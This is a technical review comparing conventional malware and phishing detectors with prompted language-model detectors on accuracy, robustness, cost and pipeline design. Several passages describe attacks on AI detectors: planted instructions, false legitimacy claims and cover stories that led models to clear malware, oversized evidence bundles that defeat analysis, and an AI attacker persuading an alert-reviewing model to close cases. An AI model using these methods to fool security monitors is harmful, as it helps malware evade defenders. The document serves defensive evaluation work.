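These rules are a poor stand-in for feature-based detectors in general. Nobody trained them on labelled files, and the Linux rules barely worked. A Linux program needed 3 points to raise an alert. Each YARA match gave it 1.5, and importing at least two functions from certain suspicious groups gave another 1.5. Of the 298 malicious Linux programs, 251 matched no YARA rule, and the other 47 matched one but didn't earn the import points. None of them therefore reached 3 points, but 40 of the 300 harmless programs did. The collection had no YARA rules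 written specifically for Linux malware.

Scored claims were less accurate than direct verdicts for all six models and cost more for five of them. Choi set each model's threshold using 197 other programs, and the thresholds differed widely. The example program from the previous section, which scored 4.75, would be classed as benign using Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold, suspicious using DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and malicious using Qwen3.5-397B's. Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of the accuracy gap. When Choi chose them using the test answers, direct verdicts still led by 2.2 to 16.1 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malware flagged and the share of harmless programs cleared. An older model, Gemma3-27B, did better with scored claims because its direct verdicts flagged many harmless programs. Choi left it out of the main comparison because its provider had withdrawn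 it.

Basciano and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar design. They asked 13 language models 32 yes-or-no questions about a program's behaviour, then combined the answers using boosted trees trained on labelled files. For every model, this ranked files better than asking only for a verdict. A fixed formula for combining the answers did worse than a trained linear classifier, again for all 13 models. Choi's hand-set weights are therefore a likely reason for the claim method's poor results.

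### Four changes to the evidence

Choi measured brittleness by altering the bundles of 182 programs, half of them malicious, in four fixed ways. The rules and three of the models then classified the programs again. The table shows the change in the share of malware flagged, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Figures for the two language-model methods are averages over the three models.

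| Change to the bundle | Fixed rules | Direct verdicts | Scored claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the indicators that the rules use | −34.1 (−43.9 to −24.4) | −10.0 (−14.6 to −5.5) | −29.2 (−36.1 to −22.1) |
| Add harmless-looking material | 0 | −4.4 (−8.1 to −1.5) | +0.4 (−4.1 to +4.9) |
| Insert instructions | 0 | +3.0 (−0.4 to +6.6) | −1.5 (−7.7 to +4.5) |
| Add a large volume of unrelated material | 0 | +3.0 (−1.2 to +7.4) | +3.7 (−2.4 to +9.6) |

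Removing indicators cut the rules' detection rate by 34.1 points, from 34.1% of this malware to zero, so they lost every detection. The claim method had flagged about 67% and lost a little under half of those detections. The three models had flagged about 90% of malware in the full collection in their direct verdicts. If the rate was similar here, they lost about one detection in nine.

This is the best support in MARS for the view that language models are less brittle, because the models could use whatever evidence remained. But the test put the rules at a disadvantage, since Choi removed exactly the fields they depend on and did not identify and remove the evidence the models depended on most. Choi also edited only the stored bundles, and deleting a function's name from a bundle is easier than deleting it from a working program that has to call the function.

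The rules withstood all three kinds of addition. The Linux rules that Choi describes only add points for suspicious items, so harmless material would not lower the score, as with a monotone detector. But the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the rules had only about 31 detections to lose, all on Windows. Direct verdicts lost a few detections to harmless-looking material, which is a mild form of the good-word attack.

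Inserted instructions caused a serious failure that the averages don't show. With the claim method, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious programs it had flagged before, Gemma4-31B stopped flagging 5 of 75, and GLM-5.2 none of 64. Those 33 lost alerts alone would have lowered the average by about 12 points. It fell by only 1.5, so the models must also have begun flagging nearly 30 malicious programs they had missed. An adaptive attacker could avoid these new alerts by adding instructions only to the programs where they prevent detection.

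Basciano and colleagues found that trained weights do not solve this problem. They planted instructions and false claims of legitimacy in the text given to their main model, CLM-8B. Detection based on the 32 answers fell from 59.5% to 1.5%, and detection based on a single verdict question fell from 6.5% to zero. The planted text moved only 11% of the individual answers towards "benign", but the trees had learned their weights from files without such text, and the small shifts added up. Detection by a classifier trained on the model's embeddings fell less, from 88% to 72%, but this classifier also flagged 23% of harmless files that contained the planted text. The researchers report no result for their simple classifier of extracted facts under the same attack.

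Unrelated material did not clearly reduce detection in MARS, but it caused false alarms. The share of harmless programs that direct verdicts cleared fell by 5.5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. In the main test, MARS did not limit the length of a single string, and 11 malicious programs produced bundles of 2.9 to 25.2 MB. None of the six models returned a usable answer for any of these bundles. Choi attributes this failure to a defect in the collector. A length limit should fix it, but until one is added, an attacker could trigger the failure on purpose.

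### Five facts that did as well as reading

Choi also trained boosted trees on five facts about each program: the processor type it was built for, its size, the randomness of its bytes, whether it was packed and whether it was signed. The trees received no strings, function names or code. On Windows programs held out of training, the trees had a balanced accuracy of 93.6%, while direct verdicts averaged 92.4%. Two of the six models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.2, did better than the trees. On Linux, the trees scored 88.8% and direct verdicts averaged 90.9%.

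Much of the trees' success came from an accidental imbalance in the collection. Of the 32-bit Windows programs, 88.3% were malicious, compared with 14.3% of the 64-bit ones, so processor type alone gave a balanced accuracy of 86.9%. The comparison favours the trees because they could learn this pattern from the labels, while the language models had no training on the collection. Still, if five facts can separate most of the malware from the harmless programs, a model's high accuracy is weak evidence that it identified what the programs do.

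The models seem to use more than these facts. On the 300 programs about which the trees were least certain, the trees were right 71% of the time, and the models' direct verdicts were right 84% to 94% of the time. However, choosing programs this way was bound to put the trees at a disadvantage, and the models may have recognised product or publisher names, which Choi did not hide.

Basciano and colleagues removed many such shortcuts from their own data. In a pilot, the year in a program's timestamp alone had given a ranking score of 0.83. Without the shortcuts, a linear classifier using the remaining facts still scored 0.990, close to the 0.994 their classifier scored using CLM-8B's embeddings.

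Choi did not attack the five-fact trees, so these results don't show that they are robust. They would probably be easy to evade, because padding changes a program's size and the randomness of its bytes, and a malware author with the source code can often compile a 64-bit version.

### Verdicts that change on their own

Boosted trees give a file the same score every time, but prompted models do not always do so. Choi's ten repeated runs, mentioned earlier for Gemini 2.5 Flash, covered three models and 59 programs. With direct verdicts, the share of programs that got the same decision (flagged or not) in all ten runs ranged from 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Windows to 100% for Gemini and GLM-5.2 on Linux. Scored claims were less consistent because the models listed different claims from run to run, even though the scoring formula is fixed.

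Agreement across ten runs is a strict test. When Choi repeated the direct verdicts once for the malicious programs, 98% of the decisions matched. In a phishing test by Li and colleagues, GPT and GLM models changed between 1.5% and 5.2% of their verdicts when given the same email again. Noise of this size is unlikely to explain Gemini's loss of 28 alerts out of 44, but it could explain some of the smaller changes in the table.

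### The same kind of obfuscation for every detector

*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) compares rules, trained classifiers and language models on obfuscated Python packages, providing some of the missing evidence on obfuscated malware. The researchers obfuscated packages with a tool that renames variables, flattens control flow and encodes strings. Their ordinary test set had 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages, and the obfuscated set had slightly more of each. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates.

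| Detector | Type | Malicious packages caught, ordinary → obfuscated | Harmless packages flagged, ordinary → obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Fixed rules | 82% → 79% | 8% → 2% |
| MalGuard (SVM) | Trained on features | 90% → 72% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| SAP (random forest) | Trained on features | 79% → 47% | 1% → 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted directly | 96% → 15% | 2% → 9% |
| SocketAI | Prompted in three stages | 87% → 87% | 7% → 19% |
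| IntelGuard | Prompted with retrieved examples | 99% → 97% | 0.5% → 4% |

IntelGuard, the researchers' own system, did best. It extracts the code that leads to a sensitive function call, describes what that code does, and retrieves similar malicious examples with experts' explanations of them. Renaming variables changes this description little. The trained classifiers lost many detections, partly because random 32-character names pushed their measurements outside the range they had learned.

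But the directly prompted GPT-4o-mini lost far more than any trained classifier in the table. The larger GPT-4o made the opposite error, flagging 62% of the harmless obfuscated packages. Being able to read code was evidently not enough, and IntelGuard's lead seems to come from its selected code and retrieved examples. IntelGuard also ran on a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, which may explain some of the lead.

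The researchers used the same obfuscation against every detector, and no attacker adjusted it in response to the detectors' output. They also did not report retraining the feature classifiers on obfuscated packages. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), training on such packages made a detector 2.5 times as robust.

### How a fair test would work

Nobody appears to have published a test in which one adaptive attacker has the same query budget against a trained feature-based classifier and a prompted language model. Li and colleagues came fairly close, although none of the eight systems they tested was a conventional feature-based detector. They gave all eight the same altered inputs, including phishing emails, and ran an adaptive search of at most eight queries per email against two of them. The search succeeded for 13 to 20 of 50 emails against GPT-6 Astra and for 6 or 7 of 50 against the decision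 model Jev. It took most of its phrases from earlier attacks on language models, which probably favoured Jev.

Their fixed attacks also affected models differently, so testing with one attack is not enough. A sentence presenting the email as a training example had no effect on Jev, but made Llama Guard 3, a language model trained as a safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught before. Forged results from earlier security checks made Jev miss 29% of the phishing it had caught and GPT-6 Astra miss 33%, but the GLM models missed only 8% to 11%.

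A fair test would use working malware and well-defended versions of both detectors. The random forest that Gimenez and colleagues trained on measurements that are hard to reduce would be a good feature-based candidate. The language model's prompt should at least include a warning not to trust a file's claims about itself. Detectors need such defences even if they are accurate on ordinary samples. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), phishing classifiers with ranking scores of 0.979 to 0.995 had a median evasion cost of only 2, on a scale where the lowest-cost change to a single feature counts as 1.

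The detectors should also be compared at the same false-positive rate. *One Detector Fits All* describes one setting for PyPI's maintainers, with 0.1% false positives, and another for company security teams, with 10%. The detector checked roughly 2,500 packages a day for PyPI, so the first setting would raise about two false alarms a day and the second about 250. A prompted model that returns only labels has no threshold to adjust, but researchers could measure its false-positive rate on harmless programs and set the trees' threshold to match.

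It would be fairer to give the attacker the same options and number of queries against each detector than to test both on the same altered files, which would favour whichever detector the attacker did not have in mind. The options should include harmless padding, hidden function names, packing, planted instructions and cover stories, and the attacker should be free to keep whatever works. If both detectors return only a label, neither gives the attacker more information than the other. Researchers could then run the files made for one detector through the other to see how well the attacks transfer.

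Tests should vary both the number of queries an attacker can make and the size of the changes allowed. *DroidBreaker* (2026), an attack that modifies real Android apps, evaded one trained detector for 70% of apps within ten queries, so reporting only the result after 500 queries would hide most of the difference between a weak detector and a strong one. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), a detector hardened against small changes to its features still missed 70% of malware, on average, when the changes could be four times as large, while a version hardened against the larger changes missed 9%. Tests should also vary what the attacker knows, as Ponte and colleagues did with the four attackers they defined.

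Researchers need to run each altered malicious program to confirm that it still does harm, and make the same edits to harmless programs to count false alarms. They also need to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of changing the file at all. On VirusTotal, the detection rate fell by about 50% for DroidBreaker's modified apps and by 18% for original apps that were only re-signed.

Tests of language models need an extra control for random variation in the models' answers. If a model flags a file 95% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times unchanged has a 40% chance of at least one miss. An automated search would record that miss as a success, even though the model would probably catch the same file next time. Researchers should resubmit each file that evades detection several times, and also submit unaltered files as many times as the attack is allowed to query the model.

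Many of the experiments described so far are too small for such a comparison. Choi and colleagues' Windows test, for example, used 35 files. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 20% attack success rate and a 30% one, a study needs about 290 initially detected files per detector if the two sets of results are independent. Using the same files for both detectors could reduce that number.

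## Cost, speed and access to the detector

Antivirus software on a laptop has to decide before a downloaded program runs, so the user notices any delay. An email provider can hold a message for a few seconds, and a security team working through yesterday's alerts can wait minutes for each answer. These time limits rule out some detectors, however accurate. They also affect how easily an attacker can test attacks against the detectors that remain.

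### Time per file

Ponte and colleagues timed each stage of OBELISK, their three-stage Windows detector. Matching signatures took hundredths of a second per file, and extracting EMBER's features took about 0.26 seconds. Running the program in an emulator, a sandbox that imitates Windows in software, took about 8.1 seconds. In Choi's MARS experiments, the median time for a direct verdict ranged from 2.1 to 29.2 seconds across six language models. A language model is therefore closer in speed to a sandbox than to a feature-based classifier.

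The last column of the table shows how many files must be in progress at once to get through one million a day. It is the total processing time divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day.

| Method | Time per file | Files in progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Hundredths of a second | About 1 or fewer |
| EMBER feature extraction | 0.26 s | 3 |
| Gemma4-31B, direct verdict | 2.1 s | 24 |
| GLM-5.2, direct verdict | 5.9 s | 68 |
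| Emulation | 8.1 s | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, direct verdict | 29.2 s | 338 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with decompiled code and a monitored run | 174–233 s | About 2,000–2,700 |

These times come from different machines, and the last row is based on only 20 programs. Choi's figures are medians, so the averages are probably higher. Classifiers can be much faster than OBELISK's. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes scored up to 1,000 new files a second on one data-centre GPU, far more than the roughly 12 a second needed to process one million a day. It scored more than 99% of the files within 50 milliseconds.

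### The price of one million files

Providers charge for language models by the token, usually at a higher rate for output than for input:

cost per file = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

For five of the six models, Choi assumed prices of $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. GLM-5.2 had a median of 5,358 input tokens and 593 output tokens per file, which would cost $0.00285. The average was higher, at $0.00343 per file or $3.43 per 1,000, presumably because some evidence bundles were much longer than the median. Costs across the six models ranged from $3.22 to $6.06 per 1,000 files. These are estimates, and a provider's actual prices may differ.

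At $3.43 per 1,000 files, checking one million files a day would cost about $3,430 a day, or $1.25 million a year, with 68 calls running at once. If a cheaper detector decided the obvious cases and forwarded only 2% of the files, the cost would fall to about $69 a day, with one or two calls running at once. But the language model would never receive malware that the cheaper detector had cleared, so attackers could try to keep their files under the forwarding threshold.

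Checking email can be far cheaper. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, published in November 2026, 1,000 decisions cost between $0.015 with the decision model Jev and $0.102 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The average time per decision ranged from 0.58 to 1.31 seconds, depending on the model. But the models received only a few facts about each email, such as the sender, the subject line and the number of spelling errors, so checking full messages would cost more. Accuracy was also poor. Jev made the fewest mistakes of the four models, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails.

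### False alarms

The model's fee may be a small part of the total cost. GLM-5.2 detected 91.7% of the Windows malware in MARS and flagged 1.0% of the harmless programs. Suppose 0.1% of the million daily files are malicious:

| | Files | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 91.7% | 917 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |

Only about one alert in twelve would be real. If an analyst spent five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 900 hours a day and cost far more than $3,430. Halving the false-alarm rate would therefore save much more than halving the price of the model.

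The 1.0% is uncertain because it comes from 3 false alarms among 297 harmless programs. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.9%, or between 3,400 and 29,000 false alarms a day. Basciano and colleagues estimate that setting a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate would require tens of thousands of harmless files.

Feature-based detectors also produce more false alarms as they scan more files, but their operators can reduce the number by raising the alarm threshold. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the million files would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A higher threshold also misses more malware. Basciano and colleagues' best system, which combines a language model's embedding with its answers to 32 questions, detected 93.5% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.45%, but only 59% at 0.1%. A prompted model that returns only a label has no threshold to raise.

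### Who can query the detector

Antivirus companies install signatures and small classifiers on customers' computers. An attacker can install the same product, disconnect the computer from the internet and test as many files as they like without the company finding out. They may also be able to extract the detector's contents. In Ponte and colleagues' most robust configuration, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker had extracted them.

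A company that runs the detector on its own servers can limit submissions, log them and look for accounts that send many versions of one file. This advantage comes from hosting, whatever the type of detector. A company can host boosted trees, and an attacker can copy a language model that runs on a customer's laptop.

An experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gives some idea of how much it helps to limit an attacker's queries. A language model played the attacker in a simulated company network. It wrote cover stories in fields that an attacker could control, such as a command line or the stated reason for an access request. After each attempt, it learned only the verdict of the model reviewing the alerts, then tried again. The results exclude cases that the reviewing model had closed without any cover story.

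| Reviewing model | Cases closed after one attempt | Cases closed after more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% of 27 | 56% within eight |
| Gemini 4 | 17% of 24 | 17% within four |

A limit of one attempt would have prevented more than half of the successful attacks on Flash-Lite but none of those on Gemini 4. The samples are small, and Gemini 4 might have failed more often against an attacker with eight attempts. The limit would not have stopped ALIBI either, because Choi and colleagues submitted each file only once.

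Cost is unlikely to deter an attacker who can use the same model as the defender. At Choi's assumed prices, a search of 500 queries to GLM-5.2 would cost about $1.70 and take about 50 minutes if the attacker sent them one after another. The same number of queries to a detector based on EMBER features would take about two minutes.

### Practising on a different model

An attacker who cannot query the real detector can develop an attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. For feature-based detectors, a more elaborate attack doesn't necessarily transfer better. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) tested this with EMBER features, using a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. One attack changed the features in a single step, in the direction that most affected the surrogate's verdict. Another refined the changes over many steps but transferred less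 well, possibly because it fitted the surrogate too closely. The study altered only the features and did not build working programs, so its results are an upper bound on transfer.

An attack that works on one language model may work less well, or not at all, on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually accepted ALIBI's cover story, but GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a benign verdict. An attacker who had tested the story only on Gemini would have greatly overestimated its chance of success against the other two. Crawford and McClure's planted strings, optimised on a small Qwen model, also misled a much larger model from another company, but less often.

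Attacks transferred between models more reliably in an experiment on images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) altered pictures to make models misinterpret them. One version of the attack sent 121 queries per image to a local Qwen model and none to the target, while the other sent 121 queries to the target.

| Target | Success after practising on Qwen | Success after querying the target |
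|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

Blocking queries to the target would have reduced the attacks' success rate by only four to six percentage points. However, these attacks made small changes to pixels, while a malware author has to influence a model through strings, code and file details. The work covered here includes no comparable measurement for malware.

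The choice of surrogate can also distort a comparison between the two kinds of detector. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests language models and conventional classifiers on the same altered samples, so the attacker has equal access to both. But its surrogates are boosted trees, a simple neural network and logistic regression. If such an attack succeeded less often against a language model, that might be only because the surrogates were more like the conventional targets. A fair test would also include a language model as a surrogate.

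### Files that are too large

Attackers may be able to defeat a model without misleading it, by making the evidence too large for it to process. The evidence was too large for eleven malicious programs in MARS. At roughly four characters per token, the largest bundle would be about six million tokens. Even if a model could accept that much text, the input alone would cost about $2.50 at Choi's assumed price, over 700 times the average cost per file.

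Limiting a request's length means the operator has to decide what to leave out. If the tools keep the first strings they find, an attacker can put harmless ones first. Tang and Li's spam filters, which read only the first 32 tokens, had a similar weakness. Basciano and colleagues start their list with the capabilities that are rarest in harmless software, which should make it harder to crowd them out with common ones. If a request is still longer than the model's limit, their system marks it as too long instead of cutting it. The operator can then treat the file like one the model refused to analyse.

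EMBER's feature list has the same length for every file, so large files cannot overflow it, but they can take longer to process. Ponte and colleagues found that the content their attacks added slowed feature extraction. Files that got past the first two stages also triggered emulation, the slowest part of the system. An attacker could overload the system by sending many such files.

### Attacks that raise the bill

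Some inputs make a language model write much longer answers. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) used an automated search to alter maths problems until a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned about them at length. The altered problems also made other companies' models write answers about two to seven times as long as usual, on average. The experiments did not cover malware analysis.

Choi limited direct verdicts to 4,096 tokens, which would cap the cost of such an attack. If GLM-5.2 used all of them, a typical file would cost about $0.007, roughly two and a half times the normal amount. The limit can also cause failures without an attack. Qwen3.5-397B, which wrote the longest answers, gave no usable direct verdict for 41 programs. It returned usable claims for 29 of them in the separate test that allowed 16,384 tokens. Choi does not explain the difference, but the shorter limit may have cut off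 some of the verdicts.

### Private data and local models

Sending evidence to an outside provider can expose private information. An email may contain medical or financial details, and a company's own software may contain server names or passwords. EMBER's measurements reveal much less because they do not include the text of strings. An operator can also usually calculate them without sending anything outside the company.

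Running a language model on the company's own servers avoids this exposure without giving attackers a copy, but small models vary widely in speed and accuracy. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) tested 15 models that organisations could run themselves. On data-centre GPUs, the models averaged between 0.5 and 30.8 seconds per page, and their accuracy ranged from 56% to 89%. Giving them half of each page's code instead of 5% increased the total running time by about 51%. Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, found that small, compressed language models were less accurate than conventional phishing classifiers.

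The advantage of training a classifier on a model's embeddings extends to small models. Basciano and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model this way on a laptop GPU, taking 0.205 seconds per file and reaching a ranking score of 0.995. Ten decision models took 0.02 to 0.265 seconds per file, but again ranked files poorly when they answered a single verdict question. These times exclude decompiling the programs and preparing the evidence.

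Compressing a model to fit on a small computer can make its original alarm threshold unsuitable. Basciano and colleagues' main model, CLM-8B, was too large for the laptop, so they stored its weights with about 5 bits each instead of 16. The compressed model took 0.359 seconds per file and ranked files almost as well as the original (0.983 against 0.992). At the original threshold, however, it detected only 52.2% of malware, compared with 90.3% for the full model on a workstation. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 1.9% to 0.2%. The scores had shifted towards "benign", so the operator would need to set a new threshold.

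### Models that change or disappear

Customers of a hosted model may not know when it changes. Choi accessed the MARS models through names that do not identify a fixed version, and one provider did not disclose how much it had compressed the weights. Basciano and colleagues' result suggests that a change in compression alone could alter detection considerably. When Choi later repeated the direct verdicts on malicious programs, 91.8% received the same label. Random variation may explain the differences, but Choi could not rule out changes by the providers.

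A provider can also withdraw a model, as happened to two during Choi's research, or restrict its use. Basciano and colleagues left Jev out of their malware experiments because its provider, TypeSafe, prohibits malware analysis without written permission.

Boosted trees stay the same until their operator replaces them, but their performance still changes as new software appears. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested trees over the eleven months after their training period. Their ranking score never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false-alarm rate gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. With 999,000 harmless files a day, the higher rate would mean about 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. Operators of either kind of detector therefore need to keep checking the false-alarm rate on recent harmless files. Those using a hosted language model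 should also regularly rerun a fixed set of known files to detect changes the provider has not announced.

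## Pipelines that combine language models, conventional detectors and sandboxes

Operators can usually combine different kinds of detector. An email provider can run a word filter and a language model on the same message, and a security company can send a program to a sandbox when its other detectors are inconclusive. On the third view of brittleness, researchers should test the whole system, because an attacker gains nothing by fooling one part if another still raises an alarm. But a combined system can be weaker than its best part, depending largely on which parts can declare a file harmless.

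### What OBELISK saves and loses

The usual design is a cascade, a sequence of detectors in which those that need little computation classify the clear cases and pass on the rest. OBELISK, a three-stage Windows detector that Ponte and colleagues published in September 2026, starts with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of 2,648 known Windows files. The second stage uses boosted trees, and the third uses a neural network called Nebula to classify a report from an emulator.

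In the standard version of the second stage, the trees flag any file that reaches a single threshold and send the rest to the emulator. In the other versions, they have a second, lower threshold for clearing files without emulation. At the widest setting, they clear files that score 0.037 or less, flag those that score 0.963 or more, and send only the files in between to the emulator.

Clearing files early saves a lot of time. The standard version averages at least four seconds per file because every harmless program that is not on the list of known files has to go through all three stages. Most of the other versions are about ten times faster, and their trees decide roughly 80% of the test files. Operators can also train Nebula only on the files that the trees classify with low confidence. At the widest setting, this reduces its training set from 67,611 reports to 3,373, and the resulting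 system still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Ponte and colleagues attacked 37 configurations, all set to about the same false-positive rate. They altered 700 malicious programs and counted a program as missed if any of its altered versions got through. The standard version was the most robust against almost all of the four attackers. More attacks succeeded when the attackers knew about more of the stages.

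In the version that was fastest to train, an attacker could defeat the whole system by getting the trees' score below 0.037, because the file then never reached the emulator. Nebula, the third stage, also had so little training data that it stopped almost none of the attacked files that reached it. A middle setting, with thresholds of about 0.003 and 0.997, was a better compromise. With this setting, Nebula was trained on fewer files than in the standard version, but the system's detection under attack was on average less than 10% lower.

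Narrowing the benign zone further did not help, probably because Ponte and colleagues moved both thresholds together. At the narrowest setting, the trees could flag a file only if it scored at least 0.9999, which left much more malware for Nebula, the less accurate detector. An operator could avoid this by setting the thresholds separately, with a strict one for clearing files and a looser one for flagging them.

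These results probably overstate OBELISK's robustness. The attacks targeted only the first two stages, and an attacker who could optimise against the complete system would do at least as well.

OBELISK contains no prompted language model, but early clearance is a risk in any cascade. If a prompted model replaced Nebula, it would never receive a file that the trees had cleared, however well it resisted attack. It would avoid Nebula's problem with training data, because it does not learn from the files that earlier stages leave undecided. A fine-tuned model would still have that problem. The detection figures do not apply to a prompted model, because Nebula reads a record of behaviour, whereas a prompted model often reads text from the file. The content that an attacker adds to get past the trees could therefore also include a false, harmless explanation of the file, aimed at the model.

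### Combining two verdicts

Suppose that, under attack, a classifier misses 30% of malicious files and a language model misses 40%. The classifier also flags 1% of harmless files, and the language model flags 2%. If both examine every file, the pipeline's error rates depend on how the operator combines their verdicts and how often they make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Malware missed, independent failures | Malware missed, complete overlap | Harmless files flagged, independent errors |
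|---|---|---|---|
| Alert if either objects | 12% | 30% | 2.98% |
| Alert only if both object | 58% | 40% | 0.02% |

Under the first rule, malware gets through only if both detectors miss it. If their failures are independent, the chance is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. If every file that evades the classifier also evades the model, adding the model leaves the miss rate at 30%. Under the second rule, malware gets through if it evades either detector, so the miss rate with independent failures is 1 − (0.70 × 0.60), or 58%, which is higher than for either detector alone.

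An operator who lets a language model cancel the classifier's alerts is using the second rule. This is appealing because it reduces false alarms. With 999,000 harmless files a day, the first rule would produce about 29,800 false alarms and the second about 200. The alert-reviewing model described earlier could cancel alerts in this way, and it dismissed alerts for many real attacks along with the false alarms.

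In a cascade, the first rule may not apply even if the operator intends it to. Suppose the classifier clears 25% of the malware because of low scores and passes another 5%, with uncertain scores, to the model. If the model misses 40% of that 5%, the system misses 27% of the malware in total, compared with 12% when both detectors examine every file. Even with a perfect model, the system would still miss 25%.

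A language model and a conventional detector are unlikely to fail fully independently, because they often use the same strings, imports and file details. ALIBI's edits fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 programs and Windows Defender on 10, but Choi and colleagues do not report how many programs fooled both, so we cannot tell whether the pair would have worked well together. Defender still caught 29 of the 50 altered programs, so it must have caught at least nine of the 30 that Gemini cleared, and it may have caught nearly all of them.

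An edit that fools one detector sometimes makes the file easier for another to catch. For example, text written to mislead a language model can be easy to match with a signature. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* describes a tool built to defeat AI-assisted reverse engineering. The tool slowed analysis but didn't stop it, and defenders could use the traps it left as signatures. Researchers therefore need to run the same modified files through both detectors and record whether each file evades one, both or neither.

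If a system raises an alert whenever either the language model or the conventional detector flags a program, one inaccurate detector can cause many false alarms. In MARS, fixed rules flagged 72 of 297 harmless Windows programs, while GLM-5.2's direct verdicts flagged three. Combining the two this way would flag at least 24% of the harmless programs.

The deployed version of MARS adds points from fixed rules to the model's scored claims and gives less weight to claims in which the model has less confidence. Choi applied this formula and the simpler one from the experiments to the same 9,456 stored sets of claims, and the two formulas gave the same label only 49.5% of the time. The formula alone therefore changed about half of the labels, though some of these changes were only between "suspicious" and "malicious".

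Operators can also investigate the files on which the detectors disagree. In the example with independent errors, the two detectors would disagree on 46% of the malware and 2.96% of the harmless files. Sending these roughly 30,000 files a day to an emulator that takes 8.1 seconds per file would require running about three emulations at once. The system would still miss the 12% of malware that both detectors cleared.

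### What a sandbox adds and misses

A sandbox records what a program does, and a cover story cannot remove that evidence. For example, spyware altered by ALIBI should still capture the screen when it runs. Choi and colleagues say they did not design the attack to defeat sandboxes. A detector that uses the sandbox's record is also less likely to fail on the same files as a detector that uses strings and imports, because it relies on actions rather than descriptions.

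However, a person or program still has to interpret the sandbox's record of what the file did. If a language model reads that record alongside the file's misleading descriptions of itself, it may accept them as an innocent explanation for the recorded behaviour. It would be safer to have a separate detector judge the behaviour without receiving those descriptions.

The record can also contain text from the attacker. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a monitoring tool that correctly records a network message. The record is good evidence that the program sent the message, but the attacker may have written its contents, so an instruction in the message is no more trustworthy than one in a string.

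A sandbox records only what a program does during the run, so it can miss harmful behaviour even when the malware does not recognise the sandbox. MARS used simulated internet services, so a program that needed to download its harmful component from a real server might have had nothing further to run. An uneventful run should therefore not cancel an alert from another stage.

About 22% of the 100,212 programs in OBELISK's training set failed to produce a successful emulation report, leaving 78,084 that did. Ponte and colleagues excluded such failures from their evaluation, but an operator has to decide whether to clear or flag these programs. Clearing them would let any attacker who can crash the emulator evade detection, while flagging them would cause false alarms about legitimate programs that the emulator does not support.

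Choi tested whether sandbox records helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 selected programs, with seven malicious and three harmless programs each for Windows and Linux. The model already had decompiled code. Both configurations used scored claims. In one, the model also judged how well the evidence supported each claim, but those judgements did not affect the score.

| Platform and configuration | Malware flagged without the sandbox record | Malware flagged with it |
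|---|---|---|
| Windows, claims only | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Windows, claims with support check | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Linux, claims only | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Linux, claims with support check | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Three of the four results improved, but by no more than the random variation between runs. The support check could not change a verdict, so the two configurations were effectively repeated runs of the same test. On Linux without the sandbox record, one run flagged six malicious programs and the other flagged four, a difference as large as any improvement in the table.

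Evidence of benefit is clearer on Windows, where adding the sandbox record raised the number of programs labelled "malicious", not just "suspicious", from zero to five in one configuration and from one to three in the other. All the harmless Windows programs kept their benign labels. But the trial is very small, and Choi did not keep a reproducible rule for choosing the 20 programs, so the results are weak evidence of how much sandboxes help in general.

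### Checks that do not depend on the model

A sceptical prompt still relies on the model to separate a file's true claims from its false ones, and Gemini accepted many false claims even with such a prompt. Ordinary software can check some of a file's claims before the model receives them. Choi and colleagues propose several such provenance checks, which test where a piece of evidence came from and who controls it.

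The most useful check for Windows programs is signature verification. Publishers can sign programs with Authenticode, which lets other software confirm who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a program's strings name a well-known security company as its publisher, the tools that prepare the evidence bundle would check for a valid signature and compare the name on the certificate with the name in the strings. They would then give the model a separate field that marks the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. They could also compare the file's name, size and version with those of the company's real products. For Linux programs, they could check which software package a file came from.

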